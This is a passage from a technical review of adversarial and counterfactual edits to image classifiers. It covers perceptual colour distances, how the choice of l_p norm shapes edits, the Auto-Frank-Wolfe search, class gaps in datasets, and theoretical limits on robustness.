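To exploit this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the l_2 norm in existing attacks with CIEDE2000, a formula from the International Commission on Illumination that measures how different two colours look. It compares lightness, hue and colour strength, with weights fitted to human judgements. They calculated the difference at each pixel and combined the results with an l_2 norm. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) uses the same combined figure to measure how visible edits are.

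All the attacks succeeded on every one of the 1,000 test photographs, with a chosen wrong class as the target. The best colour-based attack had a higher average l_2 norm than the best conventional one (1.13 against 0.82) and a larger maximum channel change (17 steps against about 8), but its combined CIEDE2000 colour difference was about half as large (57.10 against 111.65). The new attack minimises this difference directly, so its score was bound to improve. The example images are better evidence, because the colour-based edits are harder to see in them, though a test with viewers would be stronger still.

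A soccer ball would be a poor place to hide such an edit. Zhao and colleagues found that their method worked best in smooth areas of strong colour, and that neither their edits nor conventional ones worked well in smooth areas of weak colour. The ball's black and white panels are smooth areas of weak colour. Their pixels are saturated in that they lie at corners of the RGB cube, but their colour isn't vivid. Repainting them requires large changes in pixel values, and even a partial change may be easy to notice.

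Measurements of colour vision support this. In *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to pick the odd one out of three coloured objects, over thousands of trials each. The participants could detect the smallest differences near grey, and needed larger ones as the colours moved away from it. All the colours had the same luminance, so the study did not test pure white or pure black, but it suggests why a faint tint on a neutral surface stands out.

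CIEDE2000 cannot simply replace the l_p norm in the soccer ball calculation, because white and tennis-ball yellow are too far apart for it. *Improving Perceptual Color Difference using Basic Color Terms* (2012) explains that such formulas are meant for very similar colours and match human judgement poorly at medium and large distances. Adding up many small steps doesn't solve this, because the sum of the steps usually exceeds the difference people perceive between the two end colours. According to *Mathematical Foundations in Visualization* (2019), this happens even with two steps, when people are shown two colours and the colour midway between them.

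*Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* notes that large differences also tend to cross the boundary between one named colour and another. This matters for the ball because the edit has to produce something that people would call yellow. The 2012 paper proposes adding a term to the distance for how differently people would name the two colours, which would separate white from yellow more sharply than a count of small steps.

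Koenderink and colleagues measured larger steps. Eight observers adjusted a colour until it looked clearly different in kind from a reference, which took a change about ten times the smallest detectable one. The size of that step varied systematically across the RGB cube. All 35 reference colours had channel values between 0.2 and 0.8, to leave room for adjustment, so they did not include pure black, pure white or the assumed tennis-ball yellow. The measurements, though unusually broad, therefore do not establish how large a perceptual change repainting the soccer ball would be.

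### Cheaper ways to draw a tennis ball

Instead of recolouring the ball exactly, the search could have produced a plain, light grey tennis ball, as in a black-and-white photograph. The single shade that requires the smallest change under l_1.5 has every channel at about 0.84, which is close to how the assumed yellow would look in such a photograph. Reaching it would require an l_1.5 change of about 755.

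No other single colour requires a smaller change, because 0.84 is the best compromise between white and black in each channel. Most of that change comes from the black panels. Allowing any flat colour instead of yellow therefore reduces the original 900 by only about a sixth, and any edit that makes the whole ball one flat colour needs at least seven and a half times the budget.

Dropping yellow would also remove a useful clue. *The use of conceptual components in language production* lists tennis balls and bananas as objects for which colour may be a core feature. *The Color “Fruit”* reviews earlier work and reports that colour generally helps recognition most for objects with a well-known colour. People recognise an object more slowly when its colour is wrong, according to *Coding of Visual Object Features and Feature Conjunctions in the Human Brain*, but this doesn't mean they fail to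 recognise it.

The ball's outline would not help much either. *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions* classifies simple round objects as ones whose shapes do little to identify them. A soccer ball and a tennis ball have nearly the same outline, so recognising a grey tennis ball depends on its surface details.

Those details require a much smaller change than recolouring the ball. Darkening a white pixel to a light grey of 0.7 adds about 0.49 before the root, so a budget of 100 could allow a grey seam four pixels wide and about 500 pixels long, nearly three times the width of the ball. Alternatively, a fine grain that moved every channel on the ball by 0.05 would use about 89 and might suggest felt. The budget allows either one, but not removing the black panels as well. A viewer would have to accept a fuzzy or seamed ball with black patches as a tennis ball.

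The search could also leave the soccer ball alone and paint a small tennis ball beside it. On a mid-grey background, the budget would allow a tennis ball about 47 pixels wide, compared with 34 if it were painted on the soccer ball itself. At 47 pixels, there is enough room to show a yellow ball with a simple seam. A person asked to name everything in the picture might then mention a tennis ball, but if asked for one label would probably still choose the soccer ball, which is almost four times as wide. The classifier's label could differ, since it may respond to a small yellow ball more strongly than a person does.

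Results on smaller images suggest that changing an object's class can take a smaller edit than repainting it. If the same ball covered half of a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image, repainting it would require an l_1.5 change of about 67. That is eleven times the budget of 6 that Boreiko and colleagues used on those images, compared with nine times for the soccer ball in the larger image. Yet they report realistic changes between classes as different as deer and bird, or ship and cat.

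Those edits must have reused colours already in the picture or changed a few telling details, since they cannot have repainted large objects from one end of the colour range to the other. The task was also easier, because the target was always the classifier's second choice for the original image, and at such a low resolution a handful of pixels can change what an object appears to be. There are fewer such easy changes for a soccer ball at 224 by 224 pixels, because its black panels are large, sharp and typical of the object the edit has to remove.

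## How the choice of norm decides where the budget goes

The norm affects the pattern of an edit as well as its size, because it determines how much of the budget one large change uses compared with many small ones. Doubling the change to a channel doubles its contribution to the norm under l_1. Before the final root, it multiplies that contribution by about 2.8 under l_1.5 and by 4 under l_2. Large changes therefore use relatively little of the budget under l_1, while l_2 favors spreading the change across many channels. Under l_infinity only the largest change counts, so the search can move every other channel just as far without using more of the budget.

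### From gradient to edit

At each step the search calculates a gradient, a list with one number per channel. Each number shows how fast the log-probability of the target class would rise if that channel's value rose slightly. For small changes, the total gain is roughly the sum of each channel's gradient times its change. Without the 0-to-1 limits, the edit with the largest gain would change each channel in proportion to

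|gradient|^(1/(p − 1))

The exponent is 0 for l_infinity, 1 for l_2 and 2 for l_1.5. It grows without limit as p falls towards 1, and under l_1 the channel with the largest gradient gets the whole budget. For four channels with gradients of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the changes are as follows, as fractions of the largest change.

| Norm | Gradient 4 | Gradient 3 | Gradient 2 | Gradient 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
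| l_1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| l_1.5 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| l_2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| l_infinity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The background of a photograph contains many channels with small gradients, and together they can receive much of an edit's total change. Suppose an object fills a tenth of the picture and its gradients are five times as large as those of the background. By the same rule, the object would receive 10% of the total change under l_infinity, 36% under l_2, 74% under l_1.5 and all of it under l_1.

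An l_1 edit cannot put its whole budget into one channel, because the channel soon reaches 0 or 1. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) derives the best l_1 step within those limits. That step pushes the channel with the largest gradient as far as it can go, then the next, until the budget runs out. For random images of about 3,000 channels, roughly the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, a budget of 12 moved about 25 channels on average. At that rate, the budget of 400 for ImageNet edits would move about 800 of 150,528 channels, nearly all of them to 0 or 1.

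When Boreiko and colleagues edited a photograph of a dung beetle, the l_1 edit gave single pixels unnatural, intense colours, and the l_2 edit altered the background, so they settled on l_1.5.

### One step of the search

The standard search takes a step and then moves the result back to the nearest image within the budget. There are efficient ways to find that nearest image under l_1, l_2 and l_infinity, but not under l_1.5. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an older optimisation method that never leaves the permitted set. Each step of their version, Auto-Frank-Wolfe, has three parts:

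1. Calculate the gradient at the current image, x_k.
2. Among all images inside both the budget ball and the 0-to-1 limits, find the one with the largest gain according to that gradient. Call it s_k.
3. Move part of the way from x_k to s_k.

The last part follows the formula

x_(k+1) = (1 − γ_k) x_k + γ_k s_k, with γ_k = M / (2 + √k)

The program adjusts M during the search, up to a maximum of 2. If M stayed at 2, the search would move two-thirds of the way to s_k at k = 1 and 19% of the way at k = 75. The resulting image needs no correction, because every image on the straight line between two permitted images is also permitted.

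The second part looks hard, since it involves 150,528 channels at once, but Proposition 1 of the paper solves it exactly for any p above 1. If w_i is the gradient of channel i, the best change from the original image is

δ_i = sign(w_i) · min{ r_i , (|w_i| / (pμ))^(1/(p − 1)) }

Here r_i is how far channel i can move in the useful direction, which is its distance to 1 if the gradient is positive and to 0 if it is negative. The program sets μ, which all channels share, so that the edit uses the whole budget. If the budget is large enough to push every channel to its limit, the program does that. Finding μ mostly involves sorting the channels, which is fast even for a large image.

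This made-up example has four channels, an l_1.5 budget of 0.4 and the same gradient sizes as before. It compares the exact solution with a shortcut from earlier Frank-Wolfe attacks, which find the best edit in the ball while ignoring the 0-to-1 range, then clip any value outside that range.

| Channel | Original value | Gradient | Room | Best edit in the ball alone | The same edit after clipping | Exact solution |
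|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +4 | 0 | +0.297 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | +3 | 0.1 | +0.167 | +0.100 | +0.100 |
| C | 0.5 | +2 | 0.5 | +0.074 | +0.074 | +0.338 |
| D | 0.6 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.019 | −0.019 | −0.085 |
| l_1.5 norm | | | | 0.400 | 0.144 | 0.400 |
| Estimated gain | | | | 1.86 (not a valid image) | 0.47 | 1.06 |

Channel A is already at 1, so it can't rise, and its gradient is positive, so lowering it would lower the score. The exact solution therefore does not change it. Channel B rises by the 0.1 available. Before taking the root, the budget is 0.4^1.5 = 0.253, of which B uses 0.032. The remaining 0.221 goes to C and D. C's gradient is twice D's, so with an exponent of 2 it changes four times as much. If the search then moved two-thirds of the way, C would go from 0.5 to about 0.73 instead of 0.84.

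### Why clipping wastes budget

In the example, clipping removes all of A's change and part of B's without adding any to C or D. The resulting edit has a norm of 0.144 out of a possible 0.4 and achieves less than half the gain of the exact solution.

Clipping wastes more of the budget as p approaches 1, because the edit concentrates its change in a few channels and exceeds their allowed range. Under an l_1 budget of 12, the best step that ignores the pixel bounds adds 12 to a single channel. That channel can change by at most 1, so clipping discards at least 11.

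Croce and Hein studied a related shortcut that l_1 attacks used, moving an image back into the ball and then clipping it. They proved that the result is never farther from the original than the exact method's result, and is closer under fairly weak conditions. In their simulations, the shortcut left images deep inside the ball when a step changed fewer than 50 channels, which made the outer part of the permitted set hard to reach. The existing attack SLIDE changed 31 channels per step on CIFAR-10, and it improved when they replaced the shortcut with the exact method.

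A search that clips after every step can recover some of the loss in the next step, which may be why Boreiko and colleagues found only a small but consistent improvement from using the exact solution. When clipping happens only at the end, no later step can make up the loss. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* tested this on CIFAR-10 by limiting each channel's change to 16/255. One attack succeeded on 92.2% of images when it searched within the limit, but on only 46.7% when its finished edits were clipped to it. For a second attack, FMN, the figures were 91.9% and 3.8%. FMN looks for the smallest edit that changes the classifier's answer, so its edits are barely large enough to work even before clipping.

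### Where the changes land

To measure how well each norm keeps an edit on the object, Boreiko and colleagues used ImageNet-S, a dataset that marks which pixels of an ImageNet photograph belong to the object. They chose 2,048 images with a single connected object and edited each towards a related class. For every pixel, they summed the absolute changes to its three channels and calculated the pixel's share of the image's total change.

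| Measure | l_1.5 | l_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the change on the object | 57% | 45% |
| Average distance of the change from the object, in pixels | 14.4 | 21.2 |
| Overlap between the changed area and the object | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Changes on the object count as zero distance. To measure overlap, the researchers took the most heavily changed pixels that together made up 95% of the change, then divided the area these pixels shared with the object by the area covered by either. The l_1 edits were mostly on the object but touched very little of it, so their overlap was only 0.05.

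The l_1.5 norm is better on all three measures, but 43% of its change still falls outside the object. Boreiko and colleagues point out that some of this may be necessary, for instance when the new object has a different outline. Large objects also make any edit look well placed, because even an edit spread evenly across the picture would fall mostly on them. The difference between the norms is therefore more informative than either norm's score alone.

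### What viewers thought of the edits

The 18 researchers in the user study compared l_1, l_1.5 and l_2 edits of 94 images. For each image, they marked which of the three edits, if any, looked realistic, which showed meaningful features of the target class, and which were subtle yet understandable.

| Norm | Budget | Realistic | Meaningful | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 400 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
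| l_1.5 | 50 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| l_2 | 12 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

The comparison between l_1.5 and l_2 is reasonably fair, because the l_1.5 edits had an average l_2 norm of 11.0, close to the l_2 edits' budget of 12. Viewers found the l_1.5 edits more subtle (p = 0.00005) and more realistic (p = 0.02). The test treated the ratings as independent even though each person rated many images, so the evidence for greater realism is weaker than its p-value suggests.

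The l_1.5 norm produced tidier edits, but it made no detectable difference in meaningful features (p = 0.6), the question closest to whether an edit reaches its target. Apart from the failed bearskin edits, the worst-rated edits were those meant to turn a lakeside into a geyser.

The l_2 edits were still useful for finding spurious features and revealed the same ones as the l_1.5 edits. The l_1 edits contained too many artefacts to help.

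The advantage of l_1.5 also depends partly on how the classifier was trained. Boreiko and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a network's responses to edited and real images; lower scores mean more realistic edits. With their main classifier, the averages were 14.8 for l_1.5, 15.5 for l_2 and 22.6 for l_1. Before its extra training against l_1 and l_infinity edits, the same classifier gave 16.4 for l_1.5 and 15.6 for l_2, putting l_2 ahead.

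The search method is less likely to explain the differences. The researchers used Auto-Frank-Wolfe for the l_1.5 edits and the standard search for the others, but when they ran both methods under l_2, the standard search reached only slightly higher probabilities.

### Capping an l_1 edit

Another way to prevent extreme pixels is to keep the l_1 budget and also cap the change to each channel. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, published in October 2026, applied both limits to three attacks on six ordinary classifiers. The l_1 budgets were 4 for small images and 20 for ImageNet, far below the 400 used for counterfactual images. An attack counted as successful if it changed the classifier's answer, regardless of how the image looked to people.

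For each of the 18 combinations, the researchers looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. This cap was never above 32/255 and was as low as 2/255 in two cases. It reduced the largest channel change by a median of about 80%, and the effective number of changed channels nearly tripled. Results for an ImageNet ResNet50 include LPIPS and a similar measure, DISTS, which compares structure and texture.

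| Attack | Cap | Success, uncapped → capped | Median LPIPS | Median DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 4/255 | 89.43% → 85.51% | 0.0155 → 0.0049 | 0.0194 → 0.0074 |
| SLIDE | 8/255 | 86.55% → 83.68% | 0.0098 → 0.0073 | 0.0126 → 0.0104 |
| FMN | 8/255 | 90.08% → 88.64% | 0.0041 → 0.0025 | 0.0065 → 0.0044 |

A capped edit could score better simply because it uses less of the budget, so the researchers reran the uncapped APGD attack on each image with exactly the l_1 total that the capped edit had used. On ImageNet, the largest change in an image had a median of 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it, so the cap had spread the change across more channels. Most of these attacks evidently did not need the extreme pixel changes that l_1 encourages.

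The success rates are a less reliable measure of how much a cap hinders the attack. On one ImageNet classifier, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped edit is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed edits that would have worked.

Results were mixed on robust classifiers, which counterfactual images require. On two classifiers trained against l_infinity edits, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, APGD kept less than 95% of its success under every cap tested. This may be because such training makes small changes ineffective, so an attack needs large ones. But that doesn't fully explain the results, because SLIDE lost none of its success on the same ImageNet classifier at a cap of 4/255.

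A cap of 32/255 would also rule out repainting the soccer ball yellow, however large the l_1 budget, because turning its white pixels yellow requires lowering their blue channel by much more than 32/255.

### What a better p can and cannot repair

The best norm depends on what else keeps the picture realistic. In their diffusion method, Augustin and colleagues returned to the l_1 distance because it produces sparse changes, and relied on the diffusion model to keep the image natural. Zeid and Bender (2026) search a generator's latent space, the internal code from which it builds a picture, and use masks to get varied edits. A small change to that code can change many pixels at once, so a pixel norm no longer determines the pattern of the edit.

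Lowering p from 2 to 1.5 helps a search that works directly on pixels most when a few details distinguish the two classes, such as the spots that turn a cougar into a cheetah. The search can then concentrate its changes on those details and leave the background mostly unchanged.

Concentrating the budget helps much less when a large area needs the same strong change. If n channels have equal gradients and enough room to change, the step in Proposition 1 changes each by ε / n^(1/p). For example, to give the soccer ball's white panels a cream tint, the usual budgets would lower their blue channel by only 0.09 under l_2, 0.07 under l_1.5 and, if the change were spread evenly, 0.02 under l_1. The l_1 search could instead fully tint about 500 of the 17,600 white pixels and leave the rest unchanged.

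## How far apart images of different classes lie

The soccer ball calculation covers one photograph and one target class. Researchers have also measured pixel distances across whole datasets, mostly to find out how large a security budget can be before images of different classes become confusable. The gaps they found are much larger than the usual budgets, which suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust. But these gaps are between existing photographs, and a much smaller change can be enough to make a picture show something else.

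### The smallest gaps

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found the closest training image with a different label for each image in four datasets, using l_infinity distance. The datasets included SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses only some of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Budget | Smallest gap between training images | Half that gap | Smallest gap from a test image to a training image |
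|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

The budget should be compared with half the gap, because an attacker can edit both images, moving each one halfway until they are identical. All four budgets are smaller than half the gap. The budget for Restricted ImageNet is unusually small, but the ImageNet benchmark's budget of 4/255 (about 0.016) would also be below half the gap.

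The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicate or noisy images. Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training images because one picture appeared twice with different labels and another was mostly noise. Restricted ImageNet contained three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy pictures.

An l_infinity gap is also easy to exceed. A gap of 0.212 requires only one of the 3,072 channel values to differ by 54 steps on the file's 0-to-255 scale. Two photographs of the same cat taken a second apart could easily differ by that much along the edge of an ear.

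### From a gap to a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues proved that a gap between classes makes an accurate and robust classifier possible. Their classifier measures the distance from a picture to the nearest member of each class, then chooses the closest class.

If someone edits a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat by 0.1, the edited picture is within 0.1 of a cat image, the original. Every image of another class was at least 0.212 from the original, so it is at least 0.112 from the edited picture. The classifier therefore labels the edited picture "cat", and the same argument works for any edit smaller than half the gap. Yang and colleagues conclude that robust classifiers lose accuracy because of current training methods, and that the loss is avoidable.

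The proof assumes that the classifier can compare a picture with every image of every class, but a real classifier has only its training set. A CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 from any training image of another class, but its nearest training image may still belong to another class. With only the training set, the classifier in the proof would then misclassify the test image even without an attack.

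Trained networks also do much better on images they have seen. Under attack at 0.031, an adversarially trained network correctly labelled 93.5% of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 43.5% of the test images. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and raised their best test result from 48.6% to 52.3%. Even the 75.28% in Bunzel's more recent comparison is far below what the distance between classes would allow.

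Even when two classes are far apart, a small edit can change a classifier's answer if the classifier relies on the wrong feature. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) illustrates this with small images that each contain one vertical or one horizontal line. If the images are 5 by 5 pixels, and every pixel is 0.02 brighter in the vertical-line images and 0.02 darker in the horizontal-line ones, the closest images from the two classes are about 2.8 apart under l_2. A linear classifier that adds up all the pixels gets every image right, but an l_2 edit of about 0.1 changes its answer. No other error-free linear classifier tolerates larger edits, because a weighted sum of pixels cannot detect the direction of a line in these images.

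### Other norms and other sample sizes

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour in another class under three norms. They removed duplicates and corrupted images. Each cell gives the smallest and largest of these nearest-neighbour distances.

| Dataset | Size and channels | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 |
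|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 × 1 | 0.88 to 1.00 | 3.03 to 10.18 | 19 to 132 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 28 × 28 × 1 | 0.36 to 1.00 | 2.00 to 10.70 | 25 to 194 |
| German traffic signs | 32 × 32 × 3 | 0.07 to 0.62 | 0.90 to 19.54 | 31 to 833 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 0.27 to 0.70 | 3.61 to 18.57 | 131 to 831 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64 × 3 | 0.27 to 0.71 | 5.24 to 47.49 | 369 to 4,184 |

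An image's distance from another class varies widely within a dataset. Under l_2, the most isolated CIFAR-10 image is five times as far from another class as the least isolated one, and for traffic signs the ratio is more than twenty.

The smallest gap between classes also depends on how many images a researcher includes. Adding images can shrink the gap but never widen it, so a measured value is not a fixed property of the classes. Risse and colleagues found a smallest l_infinity gap of 0.27 in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, while Yang and colleagues found 0.212 in the full training set of 50,000. For MNIST, the figures were 0.88 and 0.737.

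Risse and colleagues say a CIFAR-10 classifier must give up some accuracy or robustness at an edit budget of about 0.25, where an edit can turn one photograph completely into another. But a classifier that has to be robust around both photographs faces this tradeoff at half that budget, where edits to either photograph can produce the same image. For traffic signs, half the smallest distance between images of different classes is 0.035, barely above the common budget of 8/255 (about 0.031).

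### Pairs that no classifier can get right

If two images of different classes lie within twice the budget of each other, an attacker can change either one into the image halfway between them. Any label a classifier gives that image is wrong for one of the originals. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used this to calculate the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve.

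Bhagoji and colleagues pair up as many conflicting images as possible, using each image only once. Each pair guarantees at least one error under attack. If 400 of 2,000 cat images could each be paired with a different one of 2,000 horse images, every classifier would get at least 400 of the 4,000 images wrong under attack, or 10%. They proved that some classifier achieves exactly this minimum. The general version is an optimal transport problem, which involves matching one distribution with another at the lowest total penalty. Here the penalty for matching two images is 0 if they conflict and 1 if they don't.

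The experiments used one pair of classes from each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2,000 images per class. Under l_infinity, the minimum error for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, where it jumped to 50%, the same as guessing, because an attacker with that budget can turn any image uniform mid-grey.

Under l_2 too, trained classifiers are less robust than the photographs allow. Adversarial training stopped working on CIFAR-10 at budgets above 1.5, although no two images of different classes in Risse and colleagues' sample conflict until the budget reaches 1.8. Bhagoji and colleagues note that reducing accuracy to the level of guessing takes a much larger l_2 budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets, and infer that CIFAR-10's classes are better separated. However, CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many pixel values, which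 by itself doubles l_2 distances. After adjusting for this, the smallest gap in Risse and colleagues' table is larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10.

Lower bounds of this kind apply only to the images used to calculate them. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) tested how much this matters by replacing each image with a cloud of noisy copies. The wider the cloud, the higher the minimum error. Noisy copies only roughly approximate photographs outside the dataset, but the result shows that a minimum error of zero can depend on having few images. More recent work, including *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025), extends the bounds from two classes to many.

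### Closer than any photograph

The distance from an image to the nearest photograph of another class is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest edit that would change the image's class. An edit of that size is enough, since it could replace one photograph with the other. A smaller edit may also be enough, because the photographs in a dataset are a tiny sample of the pictures people would recognise.

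Counterfactual images suggest that pictures of different classes can lie closer together than the photographs in a dataset do. On CIFAR-10, Boreiko and colleagues edited a frog towards a cat and a car towards a truck within an l_2 budget of 2.5. When they used robust classifiers, the edited pictures showed features of the target class. That budget is less than the smallest l_2 distance that Risse and colleagues measured between photographs of different classes, which was 3.61.

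As on ImageNet, the result depended on which classifier guided the search. Boreiko and colleagues compared seven classifiers. The three that produced the best images had all been trained against l_2 attacks, while one trained only with random noise produced minimal changes.

The user study covered only ImageNet images, so it doesn't show that these edits change the label a human would give. Some of the CIFAR-10 edits at an l_1.5 budget of 6 also failed to reach the target or left traces of the original object. The study by Bartoldson and colleagues provides better evidence, since a small panel assigned roughly 280 CIFAR-10 images to a wrong class after edits of at most 8/255. Those edits are less than a third of the 0.106 that seems safe given the gap between photographs. The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof would keep the original label for every one of these images, which is correct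 by the proof's standard even though the panel chose a different label.

### Unrelated photographs

The largest possible l_2 distance between two 224 by 224 images is √150,528, or about 388, which is the distance between a picture made only of saturated pixels and its exact negative. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Consistent with this, channel values in ImageNet have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so two unrelated pictures should be roughly √(2 × 0.23² × 150,528) ≈ 126 apart.

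The l_2 budget of 12 for counterfactual images is about 9% of the typical distance between images of different classes, so a search cannot replace the original with a photograph of the target class and has to build on what the original already contains.

Repainting the assumed soccer ball, by contrast, required an l_2 change of 153. Turning the ball yellow and leaving the other half of the picture untouched would therefore change the pixel values more than replacing the whole photograph with a typical unrelated one. The same is roughly true under l_1.5, where the repainting required about 900 and two photographs 130 apart under l_2 can be at most about 950 apart. Ordinary photographs contain many middling values, so even unrelated ones often have fairly similar values at the same pixel, whereas the values for yellow and black are far apart.

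### A theorem about every possible image

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, reach a much more pessimistic result than Yang and colleagues. They consider every picture that an n by n grid can hold, including those that look like static, and any rule that divides these pictures into classes. The theorem applies to every class that contains at most half of all possible pictures. For any c above 0, fewer than a fraction 2e^(−2c²) of the pictures in such a class keep their label under every edit of l_p norm up to

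(2 + c · √h · n)^(1/p)

where h is the number of colour channels and p is at least 1. At 224 by 224 pixels with c = 1.63, the fraction is 1% and the expression in brackets is about 634. More than 99% of the pictures in the class can therefore change class through edits to 634 of their 150,528 channels. The corresponding limit is 74 under l_1.5 and 25 under l_2. A second theorem, which takes into account that each channel has 256 possible values, lowers the l_2 figure to 6.3.

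The proof treats each possible picture as a point and links two points if they differ in exactly one channel. In such a network, any set that fills at most half the space grows quickly when one adds its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. Suppose more than 1% of a class lay over 634 steps from its edge. Expanding that part by 634 steps would produce a set that stays inside the class but is larger than it, which is impossible. The result extends to other norms because no channel can change by more than 1, so changing k channels gives an l_p norm of at most k^(1/p).

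The theorem is consistent with the failed soccer ball edit, which had an l_1.5 budget of 100. It guarantees only that the label can change to something else, which may be "no recognisable object" rather than a tennis ball. It also covers most pictures in a class rather than all of them, and every pixel grid counts equally. Among all the grids that a person would call a soccer ball, clean photographs are almost certainly vastly outnumbered by versions so noisy that the ball is only just visible. A little more noise is enough to hide the ball in those versions.

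For another proof, Dai and Gifford use a classifier that adds up all the channel values and gives one label if the total is below half the maximum and another label otherwise. At 224 by 224 pixels, half the maximum is 75,264. The total for a picture of random static has a standard deviation of 112 and is usually within a few hundred of that midpoint, so an l_1 edit of a few hundred is often enough to change the label. A slightly dark photograph with an average channel value of 0.4 has a total about 15,000 below the midpoint, so changing its label takes an edit of about that size. The theorem is true of this classifier because nearly all possible pictures are static, but it gives no useful limit for the photograph.

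Dai and Gifford apply their result to people. They imagine someone in a room who labels each picture on a screen or leaves it unlabelled. A computer stores the answers so that a repeated picture always gets the same one. If static stays unlabelled, the labelled pictures make up less than half of the total, and a small edit can turn most labelled pictures into unlabelled ones. They connect this with line drawings, which can add a recognisable parachute to a photograph or to static by changing few pixels. They acknowledge that adding a line drawing can still be a large change under l_2.

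A theorem about photographs would have to count only realistic pictures. Dai and Gifford mention earlier work that does this by considering the images a generative model can produce, so the resulting limits depend on the model.

### Whether low resolution explains the easier edits

Boreiko and colleagues attribute their success with distant classes on CIFAR-10, such as deer and bird, to the images' low resolution. Budgets at different resolutions can be compared by dividing each l_p budget by d^(1/p), where d is the number of channel values in the image. The result is how much each value would change if the edit used its whole budget and changed all values equally.

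| Norm | Images | Budget | d^(1/p) | Change per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1.5 | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 211 | 0.028 |
| l_1.5 | ImageNet, usual budget | 50 | 2,830 | 0.018 |
| l_1.5 | ImageNet, soccer ball | 100 | 2,830 | 0.035 |
| l_2 | CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 55 | 0.045 |
| l_2 | ImageNet, usual budget | 12 | 388 | 0.031 |

The usual budgets allowed about two-thirds as much change per channel in the ImageNet edits as in the CIFAR-10 edits, which accounts for some of the difference. It does not account for the soccer ball, whose budget of 100 allowed more change per channel than the CIFAR-10 edits had.

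Enlarging a small picture leads to the same conclusion. Scaling a CIFAR-10 image and its edit up to 224 by 224, by turning each pixel into a 7 by 7 block, increases the edit's l_1.5 norm from 6 to about 80. An edit that turned a deer into a bird would still fit within the soccer ball's budget. It would look blocky, though, and a convincing bird at the higher resolution would also need feathers, an eye and clean outlines. Small images are easier to convert because viewers do not expect these details, so the search does not have to supply them.

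Changing only the number of pixels in a photograph does not change the relative size of an edit. Photographs also differ in this way from the pictures in Dai and Gifford's theorem, where the share of channels that have to change falls from about 3% at 32 by 32 pixels to 0.4% at 224 by 224.

The two sets of edits differed in other ways too. The CIFAR-10 targets were easier, since each was the classifier's second choice rather than a random related class. The CIFAR-10 classifier was also a better guide, with 90.8% accuracy on unedited images against 57.5% for ImageNet's, although telling ten classes apart is much easier than telling 1,000 apart.

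Boreiko and colleagues did not vary resolution alone. One could test its effect by shrinking the soccer ball photograph to 32 by 32 pixels, training a robust classifier on ImageNet pictures of that size, and repeating the search with an l_1.5 budget of about 7.5, which allows the same change per channel as the original budget of 100. If a tennis ball appeared, the missing detail would be the likely reason. If the black panels remained, low resolution would not be enough to overcome the ball's colours.

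## When a small budget does change what people see

Photographs of animals are easier to change than the soccer ball was. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) edited such photographs within an l_2 budget of 30, less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. When the edits only had to hide the original animal, about 90% of people's answers no longer named it. When the edits were meant to make people see a particular new animal, about 60% of answers named that animal.

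### The nine-animal experiment

The photographs came from Restricted ImageNet, whose nine categories are dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Gaziv and colleagues chose them because many people do not know ImageNet's 1,000 narrower classes. For each photograph, the search made one edit that only had to move the classifier away from the original animal, and eight more meant to move it toward each of the other animals.

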